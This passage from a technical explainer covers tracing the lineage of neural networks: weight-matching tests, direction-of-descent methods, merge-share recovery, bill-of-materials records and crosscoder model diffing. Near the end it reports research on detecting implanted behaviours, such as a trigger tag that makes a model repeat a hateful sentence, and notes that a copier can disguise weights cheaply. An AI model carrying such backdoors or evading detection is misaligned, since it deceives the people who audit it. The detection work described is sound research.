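Thakur and Khoury's method works on networks made of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Most language models have this design. For each block, the method multiplies the matrix of outgoing weights by the matrix of incoming weights. In the small network P from earlier, this means multiplying each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adding the results, which gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × 5 = 1. Network Q, which has the same units in the opposite order, gives (−1) × 5 + 2 × 3 = 1. Doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the result either. In a real block the result is a large square matrix, so unrelated models can differ in far more ways than they could with a single number.

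In trained networks, the diagonal entries of these matrices tend to share a common value well away from zero, whether or not the networks are related, so this feature is not evidence of common origin. When Thakur and Khoury used it alone to detect common origin, the AUC was 0.417, worse than guessing. They therefore subtract the average of the diagonal entries from each entry and compare what remains, which they call the centred residual. A score of 1 means that the residuals match, and unrelated models should score near 0.

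They tested this on small language models with the GPT-2 design.

| How the second model was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| quantization | 0.999 |
| fine-tuning with LoRA, then merging the changes into the weights | 0.998 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 0.980 |
| pruning 30–70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| distillation | 0.002 |
| separate training | 0.003 |

Among public models, Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 when compared with its chat version and 0.336 with CodeLlama, which was trained much further. None of the seven unrelated models with similar architecture scored above 0.0004. The gap between related and unrelated models is large, but the test set included descendants of only three original models.

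Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score of any unrelated model. Under this rule, seven unrelated models can't support a probability lower than 1 in 8, however high the suspect scores. MDIR's estimate for a similar match could have hundreds of thousands of zeros after the decimal point, mainly because MDIR relies on a mathematical model of unrelated weights, while Thakur and Khoury count actual examples, which are scarce. Their figure is less impressive but easier to defend to someone who doubts MDIR's mathematical model.

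Their score also doesn't change when someone shuffles or rescales the hidden units, whereas a simple comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal when they shuffled the units of four well-known fine-tuned models. They also tried to disguise a small network by training it to lower the score. Bringing the score down to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. The 1.5% increase suggests that a determined copier could escape this test with little added error, at least with a small network. The method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and channels.

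Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ask a broader question: how closely two models are related in any sense, including through a shared recipe. They calculate the overall size of each layer's weights as the square root of the sum of their squares, then score how similarly this size rises and falls from the first layer to the last in the two models. Pairs of models from different organisations averaged 0.311. Models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.650. Models trained from the same base all scored at least 0.997.

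The method clearly separates models with a common base from the rest, but it is much less reliable at recognising a shared training recipe. The AUC for telling same-series pairs from unrelated ones was 0.850. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.622, higher than the 0.451 for the two sizes of Llama 2. Some same-series scores were also sensitive to noise. The score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029 when Chen and colleagues added noise chosen to be too weak to harm the models. A middling score is therefore not enough to support an accusation of copying weights.

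### Why similar outputs are weak evidence

Developers often train models on overlapping data for the same tasks, so similar outputs are likely whether or not the weights have a common origin. Zhu and colleagues measured how much several models' next-token predictions differed from Llama 2's. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more than the original Llama and Amber did, although neither of those models shares Llama 2's starting weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite a 2025 finding that many models of different origin give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

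Distillation makes outputs even more alike. The distilled models in Thakur and Khoury's experiment predicted the same next token as their teachers 79% of the time, 1.4 percentage points more often than separately trained models did, but their weight scores were still close to zero.

Odd outputs, such as the earlier example of a wheelchair labelled as a pram, are more informative. In June 2024, a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub accused the makers of Llama3-V of taking work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models answer questions about pictures. Zhang and Goldstein report that asking for the modern equivalents of rare ancient Chinese characters, shown as inscriptions, was a useful test. Few developers would train a model to read such inscriptions, so a model that can read them is probably connected to one that was trained to.

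The inscriptions alone can't show what the connection was. Copied weights would explain the ability, but so would training on the same unusual data or on the other model's answers. Zhang and Goldstein add that the result depends heavily on which questions investigators ask, and that outsiders may not know the most revealing ones.

A developer who has kept its training records can get stronger evidence from a suspect model's outputs, without seeing the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that use the order of a model's training documents. Models tend to retain more of the documents that come late in training, and the order is usually random, so it is another arbitrary detail that a separately trained model wouldn't reproduce. But the tests require either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.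 An outsider can run them only if the developer discloses at least part of the training order.

### From benchmarks to real disputes

All the methods above, except such tests and behavioural clues, require the weights of both models. If a company offers its model only through a website, an outsider usually can't get the weights. A court or regulator might order the company to give an expert access, but the expert would need some assurance that the company had handed over the weights it actually uses.

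Benchmark pairs are also likely to be easier to test than disputed ones. Researchers choose pairs with a documented relationship, and developers who document a model's origin have little reason to disguise it. Zhang and Goldstein say that in almost all real cases, including every model in LeaFBench, nobody has rearranged the attention heads' internal channels. Their method can detect some such rearrangements, but if someone rotates the channels arbitrarily instead of renumbering them, the embedding tables may show no significant match, and the investigator has to check the other layers before concluding anything.

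PDF's results show how much the choice of pairs matters. It was nearly perfect on LeaFBench, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it gave 0.956 to the unrelated models Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. All their pairs with a common base scored at least 0.997, so a strict threshold would still have separated those pairs from this one, but a threshold of 0.95 would have wrongly identified the two models as related.

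The benchmark labels used to judge these methods can be doubtful. Chen and colleagues list Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B as models from the same series without a common base. But AWM, a method that compares attention weights, gave this pair a score of 0.667 and the other nine same-series pairs scores of at most 0.085. This may be because Mixtral started from some of Mistral-7B's weights. If so, the benchmark would count a correct report of common origin as an error.

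In a real dispute, there may be no agreed answer. Zhang and Goldstein included Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, the model at the centre of the 2025 argument over Alibaba's Qwen, in a comparison of 25 models, but listed its origin as unclear. They say their method can provide evidence of possible copying but isn't designed for direct accusations.

### Verdicts on the four encoders

An image encoder has no vocabulary, so the auditor can't use MDIR's embedding step on E1 and its possible relatives. She can instead compare the order of their hidden units or use centred residuals, since all five encoders have the same architecture. Thakur and Khoury tried centred residuals on small image networks, where descendants scored at least 0.695 and unrelated networks at most 0.004.

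| Encoder | Hash compared with E1 | Expected result of a weight test | Common origin with E1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2, exact copy | same | perfect match | yes |
| E3, fine-tuned copy | different | strong match | yes |
| E4, same data and method | different | no match | no |
| E5, trained on E1's outputs | different | no match | no |

For E2, the hash is enough. If the makers of system B had quantized the file, the auditor would need a weight test, which should still give a score close to 1. E3 needs a weight test, and the score will depend on how long it was trained on medical scans. Even a score as low as CodeLlama's 0.336 would be strong evidence of a common origin if unrelated encoders scored close to zero. To support a probability of 1 in 20 by Thakur and Khoury's method, the auditor would need 19 unrelated encoders of the same architecture for comparison.

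E4 counts as having a separate origin from E1 because it started from new random weights. If the company had reused E1's seed, the two encoders would have started with the same random weights and would therefore have a common origin by Zhang and Goldstein's definition, even though E4 would have inherited nothing that E1 had learned.

E5 has no common origin with E1 either, but a negative weight test doesn't rule out that E5's makers used E1. If E1's licence forbids training other models on its outputs, E1's owner would have to look for odd mistakes that E5 shares with E1, or for records of who requested those outputs.

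## Finding which model came first and which parts were reused

A weight test that finds a common origin for E1 and E3 gives the same result whichever encoder the auditor names first, so it doesn't show whether E3 came from E1, E1 came from E3, or both came from an older encoder. The answers to questions about licences and inherited faults depend on which of these happened.

Dates sometimes show which model came first. A dated hash proves that a file existed by a certain day, and no model can descend from one that didn't exist yet. But either model's developer may have had an earlier version that it never published. When dated records don't settle the order, an investigator has to look for something that training changes in a predictable direction.

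### Outliers in the weights

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues found a clue to which model came first in the number of outliers, weights that lie unusually far from the average. They measured this with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the weights' distances from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Suppose a layer has ten weights, four of 1, four of −1, one of 3 and one of −3. Its kurtosis is 17 / 2.6², or about 2.5. If training shrinks the two outliers to 2 and −2, the kurtosis falls to about 1.6.

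Kurtosis rose almost steadily while models trained on large, general datasets and fell almost steadily while they specialised in a narrow task. The researchers suggest that general data requires a wider variety of weights, but they offer this only as an intuition. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but none changed as consistently.

The MoTHer method needs the weights of every model and the kind of training each one received. It first sorts the models into families by the distance between their weights. Within a family, the closest pairs are usually parent and child. The method adds a penalty to the distance for every link that runs the wrong way according to kurtosis, and an algorithm picks the family tree with the smallest total of distances and penalties. Because the penalty is only 0.3 times the average distance, a misleading kurtosis value can't outweigh a large difference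 in distance.

The researchers tested the method on collections of 105 image models, with each collection descended from five unrelated originals. They counted a link as correct only if the method paired the right two models and identified which came from the other. Accuracy was 94% for ordinary fine-tuning and between 96% and 100% for LoRA, where the method used a distance measure designed for the small matrices that LoRA adds. For a collection that mixed the two kinds of training, the paper gives both 83% and 90%. In a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy was 79%.

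The method's main weakness is that its user must specify which kind of training took place. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers treated each new version as the product of more general training, which reverses the rule. They recovered every link but one, placing version 1.4 under version 1.3 instead of beside it. Had they treated the versions as specialised, kurtosis would have given the wrong direction throughout. An investigator who knows that one model is general and the other specialised already has a good idea which came first. If two companies each claim that the other copied its general-purpose model, the investigator may not know which rule to apply.

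### Testing a claimed parent

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method for checking a specific claim that one model is the parent of another. The method needs the weights of both models, the weights from which the parent's training started, and a set of test inputs, taken from the parent's training data where possible.

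The method builds a third network from the other weights:

third network = parent's starting weights + parent's weights − child's weights

If a weight started at 0.2 and is 0.9 in the parent and 0.7 in the child, it is 0.4 in the third network. This network is meant to represent the knowledge that fine-tuning removed or altered. If it does, combining it with the knowledge left in the child should recover the parent's knowledge. The researchers run all three networks on the same inputs and turn the responses into lists of numbers. A small trained network combines the child's list with the third network's, and the final score is the similarity between the result and the parent's list.

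For one family of image classifiers, the scores clustered as follows.

| Relation of the claimed parent to the child | Typical score |
|---|---|
| parent | 0.83–0.88 |
| grandparent | 0.54–0.57 |
| great-grandparent | 0.39–0.45 |
| unrelated | 0.00–0.20 |

Across the image classifiers, with a threshold of 0.3, the method identified at least 98% of true descendants and wrongly accepted at most 3% of unrelated models. It identified 97% of descendants in families based on Llama 3.1 and 99% in those based on Qwen2.5. In tests of whether it could reject a grandparent or other close relative passed off as the parent, the AUC ranged from 0.952 to 0.999.

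Those tests show that the method can identify a child's parent among its older relatives. To decide which of two models is older, an investigator would have to score the pair in both directions, which requires the starting weights of both models, and companies rarely publish those. Shang and colleagues couldn't get the starting weights for Llama-3.1-8B, so they used the released model as the starting point and treated models fine-tuned from it as the parents. That workaround doesn't help much if Llama-3.1-8B is the disputed parent.

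The researchers also give a proof that only a true descendant can satisfy the relation between the three networks. But the proof assumes that the difference between unrelated models lacks the necessary structure, which is most of what they set out to prove, so the measured scores are better evidence.

Distillation weakens the test. When the researchers distilled a descendant into a small network of a different design, they detected the connection 76% of the time if the small network was 65% accurate, and 36% of the time if it was 49% accurate. They call the 76% rate almost perfect, though it misses about one case in four. A positive result is also harder to interpret, because the test can detect distilled networks, which contain no copied weights.

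### Working out the order from outputs

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses the probability a model gives to each word of a text to infer which models were derived from which. Some companies let customers see these probabilities but not the model's weights. Fine-tuning makes a model give higher probability to the texts it trained on, and models derived from it tend to inherit the increase.

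The investigator needs to know which model is the original and to have sample texts for every task that developers might have used for fine-tuning. For each possible parent and child, she calculates how much the average log-probability per token changes from parent to child on each task. A real parent and child should differ on only one task, the one used to train the child. The score for a link is therefore the largest increase minus either the second-largest increase or the size of the largest fall, whichever is greater.

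Suppose a developer trains model R on maths problems to make G, and then trains G on translation to make C. Maths training raises the maths result by 0.8, and translation training raises the translation result by 0.5.

| Possible link | Change on maths | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R to G | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| G to C | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| R to C | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| C to G | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

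An algorithm then chooses the tree with the highest total score. The true order, R to G to C, scores 1.3, while making R the parent of both G and C scores 1.1. But if translation training had added only 0.2, the link from R to C would score 0.6 and the link from G to C only 0.2, so the method would wrongly make R the parent of C. In a chain like this, the method mistakes the grandparent for the parent whenever the earlier training had more than twice the effect of the later training. This could easily happen, because maths training had a far larger effect than the other tasks in the experiments.

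The researchers built 25 trees, each with seven or nine models. The method identified 74% of parents correctly when the sample texts were the actual training examples, and 56% when they were new examples of the same kind. Comparing the models' next-token predictions, with the original model given, identified 62% with the training examples and 51% with new ones. A simpler version of the method, which compares the sets of tasks each model seems to have learned, did better with the training examples (84%) but worse with new ones (50%).

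The worst results came from trees based on Llama-3.1-8B. With new examples, the main method found 23% of the parents in these trees, whereas calling every model a child of the original would have found 33%. An investigator who doesn't know the original can guess that it is the model whose results vary least between tasks. This guess was right in 22 of 25 trees with the training examples and in 15 with new ones. The method therefore suits a company that gave a contractor the training data and wants to check what came back.

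### Matching models layer by layer

A developer may reuse only part of a model, or use one part twice. MDIR, the test that matches the channels of two models' embedding tables, can also compare individual layers. Zhang and Goldstein applied it to SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer language model made from the 32-layer Mistral-7B. The matches showed that SOLAR was built from Mistral's first 24 layers followed by Mistral's last 24, as SOLAR's technical report says, so layers 9 to 24 occur twice. REEF, which compares internal activity, showed this pattern less clearly.

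A tool that matches layers one to one can miss such reuse altogether. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA returned "no match" for SOLAR, with a note that the number of layers differed. This result means only that the tool couldn't compare the models, but a careless reader could take it to mean that SOLAR has no connection with Mistral.

The pattern of matches can also show how a developer changed the model. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Goldstein plotted the two models' matching channels and got an irregular sloping line, which indicates that pruning kept about half of the channels and left them in order. The estimated probability of such a match by chance was 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸.

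Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several parallel blocks, called experts. Its makers upcycled it from the smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B. The plot showed a straight diagonal for the embedding table and the attention layers, so the larger model had kept all their channels in the same order. The estimated probability was 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. This estimate depends heavily on how many channels match, so it doesn't mean that the two Qwen models are more closely related than the two Llama models.

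Continued training leaves the same straight diagonal if the developer keeps the architecture. MDIR also matched newer models in the RWKV family, which aren't transformers, with the older versions their makers had upgraded. For example, RWKV-7-World-2.9B came from RWKV-6-Finch-3B. A developer can keep the embedding table while redesigning the layers, so a match between embedding tables doesn't show how much of the rest of the model the developer kept.

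Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that MDIR can't yet determine which of two related models is closer to a third. The technical report doesn't make clear whether Qwen2.5-7B came from further training of Qwen2-7B. A match between the two would fit that history, but it would also fit one in which developers trained them separately from the same earlier checkpoint.

The pattern of reuse sometimes also shows which model came first. SOLAR's layers 25 to 40 match its own layers 9 to 24, because both sets came from the same part of Mistral. Ordinary training from a random start wouldn't produce this repetition, so SOLAR is very probably the later model. Pruning leaves no such sign. If a small model's channels match half of a large model's, someone may have cut down the large model or enlarged the small one.

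One network can also contain layers from several sources. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, joined layers from different ViT-B image models into one network and fine-tuned it on small photographs. Their trained detector identified the source of every layer. This was a single demonstration, and the detector chose from a list of candidate models, which an investigator may not have.

### One old part, several new ones

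SOLAR's layers 12 and 28 both descend from Mistral's layer 12, so neither is "the" old layer 12, just as none of a horse's legs is the original leg. Biologists call such repeated parts of one body serially homologous. The comparison is loose, because a horse's body grows its front and hind legs by similar processes rather than copying one from the other.

Gene duplication is a closer parallel. An error in copying DNA can leave an animal with two copies of a gene, which then change independently. Two of the genes for human haemoglobin, alpha-globin and beta-globin, came from a single gene in this way. In 1970, the biologist Walter Fitch introduced the terms "orthologues" for genes that separated when one species split into two, and "paralogues" for genes that separated when a gene was duplicated. Human and mouse alpha-globin are orthologues, while human alpha-globin and beta-globin are paralogues.

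Suppose two companies each fine-tune SOLAR. Layer 28 in one company's model is the orthologue of layer 28 in the other's, because the two were a single layer until the companies copied SOLAR. Layer 12 in one model and layer 28 in the other are paralogues, because they separated earlier, when SOLAR's makers duplicated a single Mistral layer. An auditor looking for every descendant of that Mistral layer would list both layers in both models, but the closest counterpart of one company's layer 28 is the other company's layer 28.

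If the Mistral layer had a fault, correcting only layer 12 in a descendant of SOLAR could leave the same fault in layer 28.

Experts are harder to trace because their numbering is arbitrary, like that of hidden units. Expert 3 in one model may correspond to expert 7 in another. In the simplest form of upcycling, all the experts also start as copies of the same block, so comparing them with that block shows where they came from but may not tell them apart. An investigator can match the experts of two later models by the differences the experts developed before those models separated.

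### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Merging raises the opposite problem, because one new part comes from several old ones. An investigator who has the weights of the likely parents can estimate how much each contributed. Suppose a developer mixes 70% of model A with 30% of model B, and a little further training raises the first weight from 1.14 to 1.15. The investigator then has to estimate the 70/30 split from weights that no longer match the mix exactly.

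| Weight | A | B | Exact 70:30 mix | Merged model as found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| second | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| third | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The investigator looks for the share *a* of A that brings *a* × A + (1 − *a*) × B closest to the merged model. Closest means having the smallest sum of squared errors, which makes this a least-squares problem. It is a constrained one because the two shares must add up to 1. She subtracts B from both A and the merged model:

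- A − B = (0.2, −0.4, 0.2)
- merged model − B = (0.15, −0.28, 0.14)

She then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products to get 0.17, and divides by the sum of the squares of the first list, 0.24. The answer is about 0.708, so she estimates that the mix was 71% A and 29% B.

Requiring the shares to add up to 1 matters because the parents of a merge are usually fine-tuned from one base and have almost the same weights. Without this constraint, many very different pairs of shares would fit nearly as well. Subtracting one parent removes what they have in common and leaves the changes from fine-tuning, which tend to be unrelated. The constraint also holds for recipes that add the parents' changes to the base. For example, adding 70% of A's changes and 70% of B's to the base gives 0.7 × A + 0.7 × B − 0.4 × base, and these shares still add up to 1.

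Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA does this by sampling the same positions in every model, so it doesn't need the complete files. They tested it on Monarch-7B, which merges three models using a recipe its author had published.

| Parent of Monarch-7B | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

For another merge, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, the overall estimate was 64.4% of one parent and 35.6% of the other. The merge's author had varied the mix from layer to layer, and the estimates for each layer closely followed the published curve, with a correlation of 0.999 for the attention layers. Two merges with known recipes are a small sample, but such close agreement is hard to explain by luck.

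Good estimates of the shares don't prove a merge, because adding a second candidate nearly always improves the fit a little, even if the model is an ordinary fine-tune. modelDNA therefore measures how much a mixture reduces the error left by the best single parent, and it reports a merge only if the reduction is at least 30%. In the example above, the merged model is 0.143 away from A alone and 0.009 away from the best mixture, a reduction of about 94%. For a fine-tuned sibling of one candidate, the reduction is typically about 25%. Monarch's was only 21.9%, partly because its maker had used a method that randomly drops some of the parents' changes. The tool therefore labeled the result ambiguous, although the estimated shares were nearly right.

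The shares also depend on which candidates the investigator includes. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch, and the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was among the candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch out and included older ancestors, one grandparent received 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry and isn't a proportion from any recipe.

### What a lineage record should contain

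Developers could spare investigators much of this work by recording where each component came from. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name one or more base models and label the relationship as, for example, a fine-tune or a merge. This entry is optional and applies to the model as a whole, so SOLAR's could list Mistral-7B as the base model but not which layers occur twice.

A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's parts, can hold more. Two widely used formats released in 2024, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, can describe AI models, their training data and their ancestors, and store hashes. The following table shows what a record for layer 28 of SOLAR should contain and how much of it each system can record.

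| Entry | For SOLAR's layer 28 | Hugging Face base-model field | SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| component and its hash | layer 28, hash of its weights | no | if the developer lists the layer separately |
| parent component | layer 12 of Mistral-7B | names the model only | if the developer lists both layers separately |
| what the developer did | copied the layer, then trained it further | general label only | in a written description |
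| other copies in the same model | layer 12 | no | in a written description |
| share from each parent | 100% from one parent | no | in a written description |
| evidence | technical report and MDIR's layer match | no | in a written description or attached document |

The bill-of-materials formats could therefore hold most of this information, but they have no standard entry for a layer map or the proportions of a merge. Two developers could describe the same merge in different words, so a program searching for every descendant of a faulty layer might find only one of the two descriptions.

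Such a record for an ordinary fine-tune needs only one line, recording that every layer comes from the layer in the same position in the parent. Only merged, pruned, upcycled or stacked models need a fuller map. If an investigator fills in a missing entry later, she should also name the candidates she compared, since with a different list she could have identified different parents or attributed different shares to them.

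## Following a component through further training

A lineage record can show that layer 9 of E3 came from layer 9 of E1, but not whether the layer still performs the same function after the training on medical scans. The auditor needs to know this before she relies on anything researchers learned about it in E1.

### Matching parts by position

Fine-tuning usually doesn't change a network's layout, so the auditor can match the parts of E3 to those of E1 by position. In the biologists' terms, position identifies the character but not its state.

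A part can stay in the same place but have a different effect. Suppose further training of the small network P changes only the first hidden unit's outgoing weight, from 3 to −3. The unit responds to the same inputs as strongly as before, but for an input of 4 the network now outputs −24 instead of 24.

Unchanged weights aren't enough to make a component the same after further training. If a developer freezes layer 9 and trains layers 1 to 8, the hash of layer 9's weights stays the same, but the layer receives different inputs, so it may respond to different pictures.

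Single units are often a poor basis for comparison. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, by spreading each concept over many units and using each unit for many concepts. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. Someone who wants to follow a concept through training therefore usually looks for a feature, which is a direction in the activity of a whole layer.

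### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find the features in a layer. Its encoder turns the layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. Its decoder has a direction for each feature, and it rebuilds the layer's activity by multiplying each direction by the feature's number and adding the results. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activity plus a penalty for active features, so nearly all of the numbers are zero for any given input. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary.

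Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, and the dictionary has the direction (1, 0) for wheels and (0.6, 0.8) for snow. If the activity for a picture is (2.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can describe it as 2 × wheels + 1 × snow.

One could train a dictionary for the parent and another for the child, but two dictionaries can differ just because they started from different random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested how well the features of one dictionary can replace those of another, trained from a different seed, in reproducing a graph of how features influence one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, replacing each feature with a single feature from the other dictionary scored 0.246, and allowing combinations of up to 32 raised the score to 0.568. A feature that appears only in the child's dictionary may therefore have already existed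 in the parent.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single list of features for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. The crosscoder reads both models' activity on the same input and gives each feature one number, its activation. But it has two directions for each feature, one for rebuilding the parent's activity and one for rebuilding the child's. Training minimises this loss:

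loss = ‖*x*ₚ − *x̂*ₚ‖² + ‖*x*꜀ − *x̂*꜀‖² + λ × Σ *f*ᵢ × (‖*d*ᵢ,ₚ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ,꜀‖)

Here *x*ₚ and *x*꜀ are the activities of the parent and child models, and *x̂*ₚ and *x̂*꜀ are the rebuilt activities. Feature *i* has activation *f*ᵢ and directions *d*ᵢ,ₚ in the parent and *d*ᵢ,꜀ in the child. Double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a list of numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With a crosscoder, a feature counts as the same in both models if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs between them. Lindsey and colleagues contrast their method with an older one that required the direction to be the same.

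If only one model uses a feature, the other model's direction for it should shrink towards zero, because it doesn't help reconstruct anything in that model. The relative decoder norm is the norm of the child's direction divided by the sum of both models' norms. It is near 0.5 for a shared feature, near 0 for one the child has lost, and near 1 for a new one.

| Feature | Norm in parent | Norm in child | Relative decoder norm | Cosine similarity |
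|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| lost | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | not informative |
| new | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.96 | not informative |
| turned | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The last row shows a change in direction, which the relative norm doesn't measure. Suppose the feature's direction is (2, 0) in the parent and (0.2, 1.99) in the child. Both have a norm of 2, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The feature's influence falls to a tenth if the next layer still uses only the first number, but the output may not change if the next layer has turned in the same way. The auditor can't tell which has happened without looking at the next layer or the output.

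Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but in a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. They present these results as preliminary, and they couldn't immediately interpret most of the features specific to one model.

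Crosscoders can also compare models with separate origins. But when Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) did this in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, a standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had almost nothing in common.

### Why shared features can look new

Some features that appear new in a crosscoder are also present in the parent. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this error to the sparsity penalty in the loss, which can cause it in two ways.

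The penalty on norms can erase a feature from the parent when it is only weaker there, an error called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and contributes 0.5 to the parent's activity and 2 to the child's, and the penalty's weight, λ, is 1. For the child, a norm of 1.5 minimizes the sum of squared error and penalty. For the parent, the best norm is 0, because any increase would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. The relative norm, which is the child's share of the two norms' total, is then 1, as if the feature were entirely new, although the true contributions would give 0.8.

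The penalty can also split one shared feature in two, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and a norm of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2 and reconstruct the activity equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favour the correct description, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

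Latent scaling tests whether a feature is new to the child. It takes the child's direction for the feature and calculates what multiple of it best fits each model's activity. If the best multiple is 1 for the child and 0.7 for the parent, the ratio of parent to child is 0.7, and the feature is plainly present in both. For a new feature, the ratio should be close to 0. BatchTopK is a correction that replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Splitting a feature then uses two of the allowed places instead of one, and a weak feature no longer adds to a penalty.

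Minder and colleagues tried both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, and most of them failed the test. The BatchTopK version found more that passed, including features for false statements by the user and for different reasons to refuse a request. (The team's relative norm divides by the larger of the two norms. If the child's norm is twice the parent's, this version gives 0.75 and the one above gives 0.67, so cut-offs from one study don't apply directly to another.)

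The researchers then checked whether these features affected the chat model's behaviour. They added the features to the base model's activity, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, a high relative norm didn't predict a larger effect.

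Even the better crosscoder, using all its features, closed only 59% of the gap over whole replies. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by the same group, reports 88% for a simpler method, a sparse autoencoder trained on the child's activity minus the parent's.

Exclusive features can also mislead by responding to unrelated inputs. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that they often did so, and that they were active about ten times as often as shared features. A shared feature helps to rebuild the activity of two models, so when the dictionary has too few places, training favours shared features, and an exclusive one tends to survive only if it covers several patterns at once. In an artificial example, exclusive features were more active than shared ones when there were 700 true features and room for 1,024, but not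 when there were 450 true features and room for 4,096.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 places for features that have the same direction in both models, and by penalizing those features much less. They then compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model concerned the sentence or the tag.

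They couldn't remove another oddity, which was that crosscoders found almost equal numbers of lost and new features in their models. This may be because some features exist in both models but are active in slightly different contexts. A crosscoder allows only one activation per feature, so it may list such a feature twice, once as lost and once as new. Minder and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs.

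Crosscoders can also miss real changes. When developers fine-tune a model for a narrow purpose, the change in its activity may be so small that ignoring it hardly increases the loss. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a term to the loss for errors in rebuilding the difference between the two models, and allowed only non-shared features to reduce that term. They tested this on ten models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word. Among the three features with the highest relative norm, they found some that strengthened or weakened the implanted behaviour when adjusted. Earlier crosscoders had failed to find such features.

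Kassem and colleagues also describe checking whether a feature is really new by pushing the parent's activity along the same direction. If the parent then shows the behaviour, fine-tuning probably made an existing direction easier to activate rather than creating a new one.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

Another way to keep features comparable is to continue training the same dictionary. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary for the parent model and train it further on the child model. Feature 500 in the new dictionary therefore starts as feature 500 in the old one, and the researchers can measure how far its direction has rotated.

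A feature's direction might shift because the model changed or because the dictionary was trained on new kinds of text. To separate these causes, the researchers trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features in four stages. The changed model again repeated a hateful sentence after a certain tag, and examples of this behaviour made up 1% of the new text.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | base | ordinary |
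| D | base | ordinary, with examples of the implanted behaviour |
| M | changed | ordinary |
| F | changed | ordinary, with examples of the implanted behaviour |

One dictionary went from S through D to F, and the other went from S through M to F. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. The researchers looked for features whose direction changed in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time, and found 169.

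A language model read the inputs on which each feature was most active. It flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to the implanted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers replaced the changed model with an ordinary one, the figures were 17% and 3%. A high proportion of flagged features therefore did not prove that the model had changed.

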